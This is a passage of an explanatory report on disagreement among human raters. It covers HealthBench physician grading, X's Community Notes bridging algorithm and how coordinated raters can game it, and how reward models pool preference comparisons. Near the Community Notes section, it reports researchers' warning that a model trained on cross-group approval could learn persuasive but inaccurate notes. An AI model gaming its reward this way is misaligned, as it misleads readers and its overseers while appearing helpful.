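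Borgohain and Mariathas acknowledge that a fully crossed model would have been more appropriate, but say it was hard to compute with so much data. When they added a term for each physician's own reading of each criterion, half of the criterion share moved to that term and the residual did not change. This could mean that personal readings account for about 8% of the variance, over three times as much as general leniency. But an even split would also be expected if the analysis was nested and the two terms measured the same thing, in which case the 8% would be meaningless. The 39% estimate for the shared part would be the same either way, because it depends only on the total variance and the disagreement rate.

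### AI graders that match physicians

OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1, its grader for HealthBench, agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. *MeditronFO* (2026) repeated the comparison on the same 29,511 cases with the open-weight model Gemma-4-31B. Gemma's macro F1, a measure of accuracy that gives equal weight to the "met" and "not met" grades, was 0.698 against the physicians' grades, compared with 0.672 for the physicians against one another.

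The model can achieve this without having better medical judgment than a physician. With 39% of the variance shared, two physicians' grades on the same case correlate at about 0.39, because both contain noise. A program that always reported the exact share of physicians who would mark a case as met would correlate with any one physician at √0.39, or about 0.62. Its correlation would be higher because its scores would leave out personal quirks and passing moods. It would also score well when it reproduced a mistake that most physicians make.

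### What predicted disagreement

Physicians working as a group had separately labeled some HealthBench conversations by the kind of uncertainty involved. Reducible uncertainty comes from missing context or ambiguous wording, so asking the user another question could resolve it. Irreducible uncertainty is medical ambiguity that would remain however much the user explained. Borgohain and Mariathas compared disagreement across 8,526 cases with these labels.

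| Kind of uncertainty | Cases | Disagreement | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 (baseline) |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Any reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

The odds of disagreement are the chance that physicians disagree divided by the chance that they agree. When there was reducible uncertainty, the odds were 0.28/0.72, or 0.39. That is about 2.55 times the odds when there was no uncertainty, which were 0.15. Genuine medical ambiguity had no detectable effect on the odds.

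This is surprising if one expects doctors to disagree most where medicine has no answer. It may be because physicians who know the evidence is unsettled can agree that an answer should say so. But when a user leaves out her age or her other medicines, each physician has to guess them, and the same answer may seem sensible to one and careless to another.

The comparison is observational and probably covers a narrow part of HealthBench. The average disagreement across the three groups is 19.2%, the same as the rate for the hedging criteria, so the labelled cases may all come from those criteria. The reported regression also does not adjust for which criterion was graded. If conversations with missing context were graded on criteria that are harder to apply, the wording of those criteria could explain some of the difference. A separate set of labels shows a difference in the same direction,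 with physicians disagreeing on 35.3% of cases where the user had given too little context and 25.8% where there was enough.

Disagreement was also more common for borderline answers. Borgohain and Mariathas measured an answer's quality by how often physicians marked its criteria as met. When over 94% of the grades were "met", physicians disagreed on 1.9% of cases. In the lowest quality group, which included every answer with fewer than half of its grades "met", they disagreed on 38.5%. Part of this pattern is automatic, because an answer with unanimous grades can't have disputed ones. When the researchers left a case's own grades out of the quality measure, the measure still predicted disagreement, but weakly.

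Missing context and borderline quality each explained only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Most of the other features the researchers tried did even less:

- None of 300 comparisons between pairs of medical specialties showed a significant difference in disagreement. Physicians disagreed just as much on cases in what seemed to be their own specialty, although the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases they graded, so this was a weak test.
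- Criteria that called for a value judgment produced slightly more disagreement than factual ones, but the wording of the criterion and the length of the answer together explained only 1.2% of the variation.
- A model using simple text features, such as word counts, ranked a disputed case above an undisputed one 58% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Numerical summaries of the full text did no better than guessing.

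Some of this failure is unavoidable with so few graders. If physicians in general are evenly divided on a case, two of them chosen at random will still give matching grades half the time. Even someone who knew exactly how divisive each case was could not reliably predict which ones the graders would disagree on, so the low percentages do not prove that the causes of disagreement are unknown.

### Two grades per case and none repeated

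Exactly two physicians graded 94.1% of the cases, and no physician graded the same case twice. When one physician marks an answer as met and the other marks it as not met, nobody can tell which of them is unusual. As in the survey of intensive care doctors, nobody can tell a settled objection from a passing mood from a single grade either. Borgohain and Mariathas recognize this limit and call repeat grading the highest priority for future research.

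Doctors can judge the same case differently at different times. Dlugos and colleagues describe a study in which surgeons considered the same 19 test cases more than once. For 12 of the cases, at least a fifth of the answers reversed. In *Diagnostic Reproducibility* (2017), 49 American pathologists examined 60 breast biopsies twice, at least nine months apart. The table shows how often they agreed with their own earlier diagnosis and with each other. Atypia means abnormal cells that are not cancer, and ductal carcinoma in situ is an early cancer confined to the milk ducts.

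| Diagnosis | Agreement with self | Agreement with others | Self-disagreement as a share of disagreement with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | 92% | 89% | 73% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ | 84% | 79% | 76% |
| Atypia | 53% | 43% | 82% |
| Benign without atypia | 84% | 77% | 70% |

The last column is a rough estimate of how much of the disagreement between pathologists is occasion noise. Two diagnoses by the same pathologist differ only because of the occasion, while diagnoses by different pathologists also differ because of settled habits. By this measure, at least 70% of the disagreement came from occasion noise rather than stable individual style. Some pathologists may have changed their standards over nine months, which would count as occasion noise here.

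Borgohain and Mariathas use the atypia result to suggest that occasion noise could make up 20% to 40% of their residual. If HealthBench's physicians were as inconsistent as the pathologists, occasion noise would make up more than half of it. But grading a chatbot's answer is a different task from reading a biopsy, and other raters have been more consistent. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters compared pairs of AI responses and later saw some of the pairs again in reversed order. Their scores on a five-point scale changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average, although different raters' judgments of meaning correlated at just 0.45. Much of the disagreement in that study may therefore come from stable differences between raters.

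### A design that separates style from passing noise

The statistical framework for planning such a study is generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book. Researchers first run a generalizability study, which estimates how much variance comes from each source, such as raters or occasions. They then use these estimates in a decision study to work out how many raters and occasions they need.

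Kreiter, Wilson and colleagues (2016), in *Examining rater and occasion influences in observational assessments*, applied this to medical students in emergency departments. They took 299 students whom three doctors had each rated on two occasions. About a quarter of the variance came from differences between students, well over half from the raters, and less than a fifth from the occasions. The reliability of a student's average score is:

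reliability = student variance / [student variance + rater variance/R + occasion variance/(R × O)]

R is the number of raters and O is the number of times each rates the student. One rater on one occasion gives a reliability of 0.24. Asking the same rater ten times raises it only to 0.29, while asking ten raters once each raises it to 0.76.

Repeat ratings let Kreiter and colleagues separate the effect of the rater from the effect of the occasion, which HealthBench can't do. But different students had different raters, so the study could not separate a rater's general strictness from their reaction to a particular student. HealthBench can estimate general strictness, because the average physician graded more than 300 cases. Kreiter and colleagues point out that the distinction matters because a strict rater may just expect more, while raters who react differently to the same student may disagree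 about what they should be assessing.

To separate all the parts, several physicians would have to grade the same cases, and each would have to grade some of them twice. The second session should come weeks later and show the cases in a different order, so that physicians are less likely to remember their first grades. If S is the rate at which physicians contradict their own earlier grade, and D is the rate at which they disagree with each other, then:

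occasion noise = S/2

stable pattern noise = (D − S)/2 − leniency

With HealthBench's figures, D is 0.22 and leniency is 0.0043. If physicians reversed 5% of their own grades, occasion noise would account for about 14% of the total variance and stable disagreements about particular cases for 45%. If they reversed 17%, which is close to the pathologists' ratio, occasion noise would account for 47% and stable disagreements for 11%. Developers would have good reason to study individual physicians' standards if the reversal rate were 5%, but at 17% they would mostly be studying inattention.

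Repeat grading could be inexpensive. A thousand repeated grades, spread over many physicians, would be enough to measure a reversal rate of 10% to within about 2 percentage points. That is less than 2% of the number of grades OpenAI had already collected. Yet researchers seldom collect repeat grades. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count of more than 80,000 papers on language technology, of which only 56 reported whether annotators agreed with themselves over time.

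Estimating the shared answer to each case would also take more physicians. If their grades share 39% of the variance, the average of two physicians' grades has a reliability of about 0.56, and exceeding 0.8 takes seven physicians.

In OpenAI's later benchmark, *HealthBench Professional*, three or more physicians write the criteria for each example and revise them over three phases until they settle their differences. This should produce clearer criteria, but the final criteria alone don't show who disagreed or why. Wahid and colleagues suggest that cancer specialists who meet to discuss patients should each write down a recommendation before the discussion. Benchmark developers could likewise collect each physician's opinion before discussion and publish these first opinions along with the agreed ones.

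## Community Notes and agreement between raters who usually disagree

Researchers found little that predicted when HealthBench's physicians would disagree. Disagreement about political posts is easier to predict, because two people who disagree about one post will probably disagree about the next. Community Notes, the fact-checking system of the social network X, uses this pattern to separate how helpful a note is from which side it favours.

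Community Notes contributors on X write short notes that correct a post or add context. Other contributors rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", and an algorithm decides which notes everyone sees under the post. The system began in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch, when X was still Twitter. At first, a note needed 84% of its raters to call it helpful. But contributors tend to prefer notes from their own political side, according to research reviewed in *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation* (2026). If nine in ten raters belong to one side, a note they all find helpful passes with 90% even if everyone on the other side rejects it, while a note that only the smaller side finds helpful gets at most 10% and fails.

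In February 2022 Twitter replaced this rule with bridging-based ranking, which favours content that people like even though they usually disagree with one another.

### The scoring model

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the model, which predicts each rating as a sum:

rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + rater factor × note factor

"Helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The rater intercept measures how generously a person rates in general, which is the source of level noise. The rater's factor and the note's factor are positions on a scale of viewpoints. When both are on the same side of zero, their product is positive and the model predicts a higher rating.

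The algorithm uses matrix factorisation, which approximates a huge and mostly empty table of ratings with a few numbers for each rater and each note. It isn't given the raters' politics, but raters who have judged the same notes alike end up with similar factors. The product of a rater's and a note's factors accounts for approval that comes from a shared viewpoint, which is one part of the person-by-item effect. The remaining approval goes into the note's intercept, which is its score.

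According to Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, a note needs an intercept of at least 0.40 and a factor between −0.5 and 0.5 to be published. It must also pass checks such as a minimum surplus of "helpful" over "not helpful" ratings. X now runs several related models alongside this one. A note's status can change for two weeks.

### Two notes with the same average

Suppose 40 people rate two notes. Thirty on one side have a factor of 1, and ten on the other have a factor of −1. The overall mean plus the rater intercept is 0.2 for everyone.

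| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Larger side (30 raters) | All "helpful" | 15 "helpful", 15 "somewhat helpful" |
| Smaller side (10 raters) | All "not helpful" | 5 "helpful", 5 "somewhat helpful" |
| Average rating | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Note factor | 0.50 | 0 |
| Note intercept | 0.30 | 0.55 |

For note A, the model predicts 0.2 + 0.30 + 0.50 = 1 for the larger side and 0.2 + 0.30 − 0.50 = 0 for the smaller one, which fits every rating. The intercept depends on the midpoint between the two sides' average ratings, however many people each side has. That midpoint is 0.5 for note A and 0.75 for note B. Subtracting 0.2 gives intercepts of 0.30 and 0.55, so only note B passes.

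With 20 raters on each side, two notes with the same average would also have the same intercept. The intercept therefore corrects for an unbalanced group of raters but doesn't favor notes that both sides support equally. The limit on the note factor separately guards against divisive notes.

### When only one side has rated a note

The calculation above needs ratings from both sides. Suppose instead that ten people with a factor of 1 rate a note helpful and nobody else rates it. The note intercept and note factor must add up to 0.8, but the ratings don't determine how much of the 0.8 belongs to each, so we can't tell whether the note is good or just suits that side.

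The algorithm settles this by minimising the squared prediction errors plus penalties of 0.15 times each squared intercept and 0.03 times each squared factor. Because the penalty on intercepts is five times as heavy, the total penalty for reaching 0.8 is smallest when five sixths of it comes from the factor and one sixth from the intercept, which gives the note a score of 0.13. With equal penalties the score would be 0.40, enough to meet the threshold. Wojcik and colleagues chose the heavier penalty on intercepts because they considered publishing a poor note worse than missing a good one.

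Community Notes treats ambiguous approval as partisan until raters on the other side agree, whereas the model of pole-balancing strategies counted ambiguous behaviour as shared.

The penalty also makes it hard for a note with few ratings to pass. Laprevotte calculates that, at its current strength, it has the effect of adding about nine ratings that show no approval beyond the raters' usual level. A note with k ratings therefore passes only if its average approval, after subtracting the overall mean, rater intercept and factor term, is at least

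0.40 × (1 + 9/k)

That is 0.76 for ten ratings and about 0.44 for a hundred. If the note factors in the example stay the same, this form of shrinkage lowers note A's score to about 0.24 and note B's to about 0.45, so note B still passes.

Oddly, a "helpful" rating can push a note below the threshold of 0.40. If the note is exactly at the threshold and the new rater's viewpoint already explains most of the approval, the unexplained part of the rating is less than 0.40 and pulls the intercept down.

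### Evidence that bridging selects better notes

Twitter tested the idea in surveys of users who were not contributors. Some saw only a misleading tweet, while others also saw a note. In the December 2021 survey, which had 7,387 respondents and used 38 notes, people who saw notes chosen by the bridging model were 41% less likely to agree with the tweet than those who saw no note. For notes chosen by the 84% rule, the reduction was 22%. Republicans rated the bridging model's notes about ten percentage points more helpful than the alternatives, and Democrats rated them about three points more helpful.

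Wojcik and colleagues had used this survey to choose among several algorithms, so the chosen algorithm's advantage may be partly due to chance. In a new survey of 15,935 users in April 2022, the reduction was 26%. The new survey also included notes that scored somewhat below the publication threshold, which may have lowered the figure.

*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared the months before and after the switch, using 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors. Ten outside evaluators judged 80 notes from each period. The later notes scored higher on average, 28.8 against 15.5, but the difference was not statistically significant.

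The contributors' estimated viewpoints also became less clearly divided into two camps. This was also true among only those active in both periods, although other changes on the platform could have contributed. Meanwhile, negative interactions between contributors rose from 32% to 39%.

Some of the agreement may come from the system's incentives. New contributors must show that their ratings match the eventual consensus before they can write notes, so some may try to predict the consensus instead of giving their own view. The original algorithm also dropped raters whose early ratings matched its provisional decisions less than 66% of the time. This filter and a check on people's own notes together removed about half of all raters and ratings. Some of those removed may only have had a different standard, as with annotators dropped for departing from an estimated answer key.

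### Few notes, often late

Contributors wrote 857,256 notes between November 2025 and August 2026, and X published 91,670 of them, or about 11%. Many of the rest had too few ratings. Laprevotte refitted the main model and found 529,847 unpublished notes that met every condition except the intercept threshold. A third of these would have passed with enough further ratings like the ones they already had.

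Published notes also tend to arrive late. Laprevotte cites earlier research in which notes appeared an average of 26 hours after the post, and about 80% of a post's engagement had happened before its note became visible. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Slaughter and colleagues in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. If only a fifth of the reposts are still to come when the note appears, a 46% drop prevents about 9% of the total.

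Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once the evidence for it is at least as strong as it was for five earlier published notes. This evidence includes support and opposition from each side. In a replay of X's data, the rule would have added 35,945 notes. X sometimes asks randomly chosen raters to judge notes, so that it doesn't rely only on people who happened to see the post. These raters approved of the additional notes about as often as they approved of notes that only X's system had published (86% compared with 87%).

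### Organised raters

Requiring both sides to agree makes it harder for one side to get a note published, but easier for a small group to block one. In simulations, *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) found that a coordinated 5% to 20% of raters could suppress helpful notes. In Laprevotte's tests of the existing system, one established account could suppress 24% of the notes it targeted, while five accounts could get 4% of their targets published. Under the proposed rule, one account could suppress 6%, but five could get 18% published.

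Some people have organised campaigns to influence how notes are rated. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel whose owner asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a published note as not helpful. The note lost its "helpful" status after about a day, though this does not prove that the subscribers caused the change.

Raters can also fake a viewpoint. If someone first rates many notes the way the other side would, the model assigns them that side's factor, and their later ratings can make a note appear to have cross-party support. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) studies this manipulation and lists some of X's defences, such as detecting groups of accounts that rate together. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) instead estimates how strongly each person's ratings follow a note's quality, and gives more weight to people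 whose ratings follow it more strongly. On notes with many ratings, its model needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to match the standard model's accuracy, and coordinated attacks changed its scores much less than the standard model's.

### A second division

People disagree along more than one line. Two raters may vote for the same party while one trusts public health agencies and the other does not. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, tested whether X's single scale is enough by refitting the model with zero to three factors. The average error on ratings left out of the fitting was 0.377 with no factors, 0.309 with one, 0.290 with two and 0.289 with three. The second factor clearly helped, but the third added almost nothing.

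Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the first scale as left against right and the second as trust in institutions, because notes about COVID and Ukraine have the most extreme positions on the second. They also estimated raters' positions from other topics and used those positions to predict ratings of the COVID and Ukraine notes. Including the second scale improved the predictions, so it does not simply reflect the subject of a note. It is less certain that the scale measures trust, since part of it may reflect region or language.

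Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided people politically, X published 72% of those that also caused little division on the second scale, but only 12% of those that caused the most division on it.

Adding a second factor would not be enough to get these notes published, because their intercepts were low in both versions of the model. It would show that raters at one end of the scale found them helpful, whereas the current model shows only weak general support. X would still have to decide what counts as bridging. If it required agreement across both divisions, it would publish even fewer notes, but if it required agreement across only one, it would publish some that divide people on the other.

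### Shared errors and divisive truths

Agreement between raters who usually disagree is better evidence than agreement between like-minded raters, because opposing political biases should partly cancel out. But it doesn't protect against a mistake that both sides make, and neither does testing for a single answer key. If most people on the left and right believe the same myth about nutrition, a note repeating it could score well and a correct note could fail.

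Notes usually cite sources, though, so raters don't have to rely only on their prior beliefs. Andreou and Sirivianos cite research in which the odds of a "helpful" judgment were 2.33 times as high for notes with an external link. Miller and colleagues report that Allen and colleagues checked notes about COVID-19 and vaccines and found 97% entirely accurate. This direct check covers only one subject, but it is better evidence of accuracy than any number of further ratings would be.

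A true statement can also fail because one side dislikes it. The share of notes that X published varied widely by topic:

| Topic | Notes published |
|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 27.2% |
| COVID and vaccines | 9.0% |
| Elections | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 6.7% |
| Israel and Gaza | 6.3% |

Notes on contested topics may be worse on average, so the table doesn't show how many good notes the rule blocks. But the gaps in coverage matter. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, Community Notes failed to flag 93.1% of the false election claims the company NewsGuard examined, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). Slow ratings and a lack of proposed notes could explain some of these failures.

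Supporters of bridging can reply that an unpublished note has not been declared false, and that a correction is more useful if people who believe the original claim will accept it. In Twitter's 2022 survey, the effect of notes selected by the algorithm did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. This is a good case for using cross-party agreement to choose which notes to display on a politically divided platform, but a weaker one for treating the score as a measure of truth or relying on it alone during an election.

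### AI writers trained on the ratings

Since September 2025, outside developers have been able to run AI systems that propose notes, while people still do the rating. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) tested one such system. Miller and colleagues report that it was slower than human writers, but that its notes were better than the human average after adjusting for how many people saw them.

*I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) reports that X runs the six AI writers that dominate Community Notes. The largest of them wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of published ones in June 2026.

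X's automated note writer uses contributors' ratings at several stages. One model predicts which posts are likely to get a published note. A version of the language model Grok, trained on what contributors had found helpful, then drafts notes, and other models reject weak ones. After a note is submitted, another model checks its ratings every minute, grouped by the raters' viewpoints, and deletes the note if it is unlikely to be published, sometimes after only three ratings. Miller and colleagues report that 29% of the ratings on this writer's notes went to notes that were eventually published, compared with 17% for the most successful human contributors.

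These methods save volunteers' time, but they also let the bridging rule influence which notes get written, as well as which get published. X limits how many notes an AI writer may submit according to its success rate. A writer with a 10% success rate can submit 50 a day, and one with a 20% rate can submit 500. Because notes about scams are published more often than notes about immigration, as the table shows, a developer who wants a higher limit has a reason to focus on scams.

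An earlier system, *Supernotes* (2024), trained a model on 2.1 million ratings to predict how individual contributors would judge a note, then used these predictions as a simulated jury to choose between drafts.

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, propose using cross-group agreement as the training reward. A reward model would predict how different types of people would rate a draft note, and developers would calculate the note's expected intercept from these predictions. Reinforcement learning would then make drafts with high predicted intercepts more likely. Each note would get one score, unlike with separate reward models for each group of raters, but broad support would raise that score more than enthusiasm from the larger side.

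Li and colleagues warn that a language model trained this way could learn to write notes that persuade both sides without being accurate. It could also learn a bland style that offends nobody. These risks are greater when training a model than when selecting notes. When a divisive note fails on X, people can still write another, but training on the same score would make the model less likely to write such notes.

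Li and colleagues suggest also rewarding drafts that try new approaches. To help raters catch false but persuasive notes, they propose having one AI system criticise a note and check its sources while another defends it. Raters could then rely less on the note's tone and more on evidence, but checking sources would not make them agree on a true statement that one side rejects.

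## Chatbot comparisons pooled into a single reward

Community Notes estimates how generous each rater is and where they stand on a scale of viewpoints. The standard method for training chatbots estimates neither. Developers pool all raters' preference comparisons and fit the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, in which the choice between two responses depends only on the gap between their scores.

Raters can't compare every possible response, so the score has to come from a formula. In the simplest version that Liu and colleagues describe, a language model turns the request and the response into a list of numbers, often about 4,000. The reward model multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. Developers fit the weights to the raters' choices.

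If raters prefer A to B by 3 to 1 and B to C by 2 to 1, the model implies that they prefer A to C by 6 to 1. This is because it places all three on a single scale of value, where the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, and adding gaps multiplies the odds. The result is reasonable if all raters value the same things and depart from the common scale only by chance, but people with different tastes can easily break the pattern.

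### An accidental voting rule

Suppose 55% of raters rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, 45% rank them B, C, A, and nobody makes mistakes. The table shows the share of raters who prefer each response to each of the others.

| | Over A | Over B | Over C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| B | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| C | 0.45 | 0 | – | 0.45 |

A majority of raters prefers A to either alternative, but the reward model ranks B first if raters compare each pair equally often. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that under these conditions the Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that orders candidates by the average share of voters who prefer them to each rival. The totals in the table give the same order.

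The scores fit best when each response's predicted total equals its actual total. A higher score raises a response's predicted share against every rival, so the response with the largest total must get the highest score. In the example, B scores about 0.53 points above A, and A scores about 0.99 points above C. The model therefore predicts that 63% of raters prefer B to A, but only 45% do.

B may still be a sensible choice, since 45% of raters put A last and nobody puts B last. But the developers never chose Borda count, and it has some odd consequences. Removing C, which is nobody's favourite, would put A first, as would showing raters A against B more than 4.5 times as often as each of the other pairs. The larger group could also put A first by pretending to rank B last, which would make the totals 1.10 for A, 0.90 for B and 1.00 for C. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters have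 an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

A developer might prefer to rank responses by their average benefit to users, but can't always work that out from comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help poorer students pay for college. Suppose including the information makes a response 1 point worse for 80% of users and 10 points better for the other 20%. This raises the average benefit by 1.2 points. If the response were only 2 points better for the poorer students, the average would fall by 0.4 points. In both cases 20% of users prefer the response with the information, so the comparisons are identical. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone,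 even with unlimited data.

### A range of scores for each response

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is. Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of possible scores. In one version, each response has a mean and a variance:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = Φ[(mean of A − mean of B) / √(variance of A + variance of B)]

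Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the result into a probability. A response that some raters love and others hate gets a large variance, which stays large however much data the developer collects.

Researchers tested the method on data from raters who had judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The model was not given the criterion used for each pair. Differences between the responses' mean scores accounted for 89% of the variance in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% in the combined data. This drop shows that the method can detect a hidden difference in the raters' criteria.

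A developer can then choose responses cautiously by ranking them on a low percentile of their scores instead of the mean. Suppose one response's scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, while another's have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The first has the higher mean, but its 1st percentile is −3.7, against −0.7 for the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this approach on requests designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one 25% of the time. A version of their method that allows score distributions of any shape did so 32% of the time when ranking by the mean, but 13% when ranking by the 1st percentile. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66%, against 68% for the ordinary model.

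The method works even if each person makes only one comparison, because it never estimates anything about individuals. For the same reason, when the range is wide, it can't distinguish lasting disagreement between people from inconsistent judgments by the same people. The mean represents average taste. The low percentile better protects a minority that strongly objects, but it would also penalise a true statement that some raters dislike.

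### Datasets that identify the rater

To study differences between people, researchers need to know who made each judgment, but dataset publishers have often left out this information. *HelpSteer2*, for example, originally gave only the mean of five annotators' scores, though *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that an update added the individual annotations.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to 21 language models. Participants wrote their own requests and rated up to four responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The dataset contains 68,371 ratings, each linked to the participant's pseudonymous identifier and profile.

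In a survey beforehand, participants largely agreed that chatbots should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of each at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. They agreed much less about whether a chatbot should reflect their values (average 54, standard deviation 26). Model rankings also depended on who the raters were. Mistral-7B rose seven places when only participants in Africa were counted, and Llama-7B fell seven when only those in Asia were. Some of this is chance, since samples of 100 people gave noisy rankings. Among Americans, even the best-liked model had only a 45% chance of producing a person's favourite of the four responses shown.

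PRISM participants chose their own topics, so a person may give low ratings because she is strict or because she asks harder questions. The same problem arises when doctors see only their own patients. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, reduced it in their Community Alignment dataset by giving many raters the same requests. The raters came from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

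| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median comparisons per rater | 19 | 67 |
| Raters per request | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 requests |

Zhang and colleagues also found that ordinary comparisons can hide differences in taste because the responses are too similar. They surveyed 15,000 people in the five countries and found that preferences varied widely within each one, for example between religious and secular advice. But when they sampled four responses from a typical language model, only 15% of the sets contained a response that expressed traditional values. If all four responses are secular, a rater can't reveal a preference for religious advice. Asking a single model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60%.

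Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, measured differences between groups with 119,890 judgments from 23,404 people in the United States and Britain. They added group adjustments to the Bradley–Terry model:

score of a chatbot for a rater = overall score + age adjustment + ethnicity adjustment + politics adjustment

Among the 28 chatbots tested, a chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its rank in the whole population by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. The formula has no term for the individual, so it treats differences between people of the same age, ethnicity and politics as noise.

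Those individual differences seem to matter more than demographic ones. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) found that examples of a person's earlier ratings improved predictions of their other ratings more than demographic details did. Demographic details usually added little, although political affiliation helped a lot on one set of opinion questions. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), ten people judged which action was better in each everyday scenario, and their inclinations were similar across the recorded demographic groups.

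### A reliability score for each rater

The smallest change to the Bradley–Terry model adds one number per rater. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, use this formula:

probability that rater s prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−β(score of A − score of B))

Here β is the rater's reliability, from −1 to 1. If A scores 2 points more than B, a rater with a β of 1 prefers A 88% of the time, and one with a β of 0 chooses at random. A rater with a β of −1 prefers A only 12% of the time, and Shejole and colleagues call such a rater adversarial. They estimate the scores and reliabilities together with a version of the expectation–maximisation algorithm, so developers don't need test questions with known answers. In their experiments, the method worked well even when many raters answered at random.

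The model is much less suitable when raters honestly disagree. Suppose 55% of raters prefer direct answers and 45% prefer diplomatic ones. The model can give the majority positive reliabilities and the minority negative ones. It then treats a minority rater's choice of a diplomatic answer as evidence that the direct answer is better, so the scores describe the majority's taste. The model would fit equally well with the sign of every score and reliability reversed, so the analyst must also assume that most raters are reliable, as in the anaesthetists' model.

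Developers need relatively few comparisons to identify a rater who guesses. If the scores are already known, a random guesser's estimated β has a standard deviation of about 0.3 after 20 randomly chosen comparisons, on the scale that Shejole and colleagues use. That is usually precise enough to distinguish the guesser from a careful rater with a β of 1.

### Personal deviations and common dimensions

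Other researchers let people want different things. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026), which concerns image generation, gives each user a set of weights:

weights of user u = shared weights + personal deviation of u

The method treats each user's deviation from the shared weights as a draw from a normal distribution centred on zero. As with the surgery rates, this shrinks the estimates, so a user who has made few comparisons gets weights close to the shared ones.

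The number of comparisons needed depends on how large the deviations are. Suppose raters on average don't care whether a response uses bullet points, but individual weights vary with a standard deviation of 0.5. A person one standard deviation above average would choose the response with bullet points about 62% of the time if the two were otherwise equal. Each such comparison is a noisy measurement of that person's weight with a variance of roughly 4, so after n comparisons the shrinkage factor is approximately

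0.25 / (0.25 + 4/n)

It is 0.50 after 16 comparisons, 0.54 after PRISM's median of 19 and 0.81 after Community Alignment's median of 67. These figures are optimistic because they hold only if every comparison involves bullet points. Learning a person's taste in many features at once takes far more data.

One way to need less data is to assume that tastes vary along only a few dimensions. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, calculate a person's reward as a weighted average of a few common rewards:

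reward for person u = w₁ × reward 1 + w₂ × reward 2 + … + w_K × reward K

The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. If one common reward favours detail and another favours brevity, a person might have weights of 0.8 and 0.2. For a new user, the developer keeps the common rewards fixed and estimates only the weights. Some evidence suggests that a few common rewards could be enough. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025), people explained why others had preferred one response to another, and chose a reason outside the study's 21 categories only about 8% of the time.

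Bose and colleagues' common rewards are dimensions on which people may differ, so they are not a shared standard. The shared weights in the other formula represent an average taste, which may include a norm against inventing facts but also a liking for bullet points that 70% of raters happen to have. The spread of the personal deviations is more informative than the average. If almost nobody departs from a weight, it could reflect a norm, although a universal habit would look the same.

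### Little gain from personal terms

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) combines the two ideas by splitting each person's weights on the common rewards into a shared part and a personal deviation. It also allows negative weights, so one person can like exactly what another dislikes.

The researchers tested this method on 200 English-speaking raters from Community Alignment, who had made a median of 225 comparisons each. It predicted 67% of held-out choices, compared with 64% for an existing reward model. Removing the personal terms left accuracy almost unchanged, so the whole improvement came from the shared part. Personal terms did not help the 141 raters with at least 200 comparisons either, and they reduced accuracy by about 1.2 percentage points for new users with only five comparisons each. The researchers found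 no reliable benefit on PRISM.

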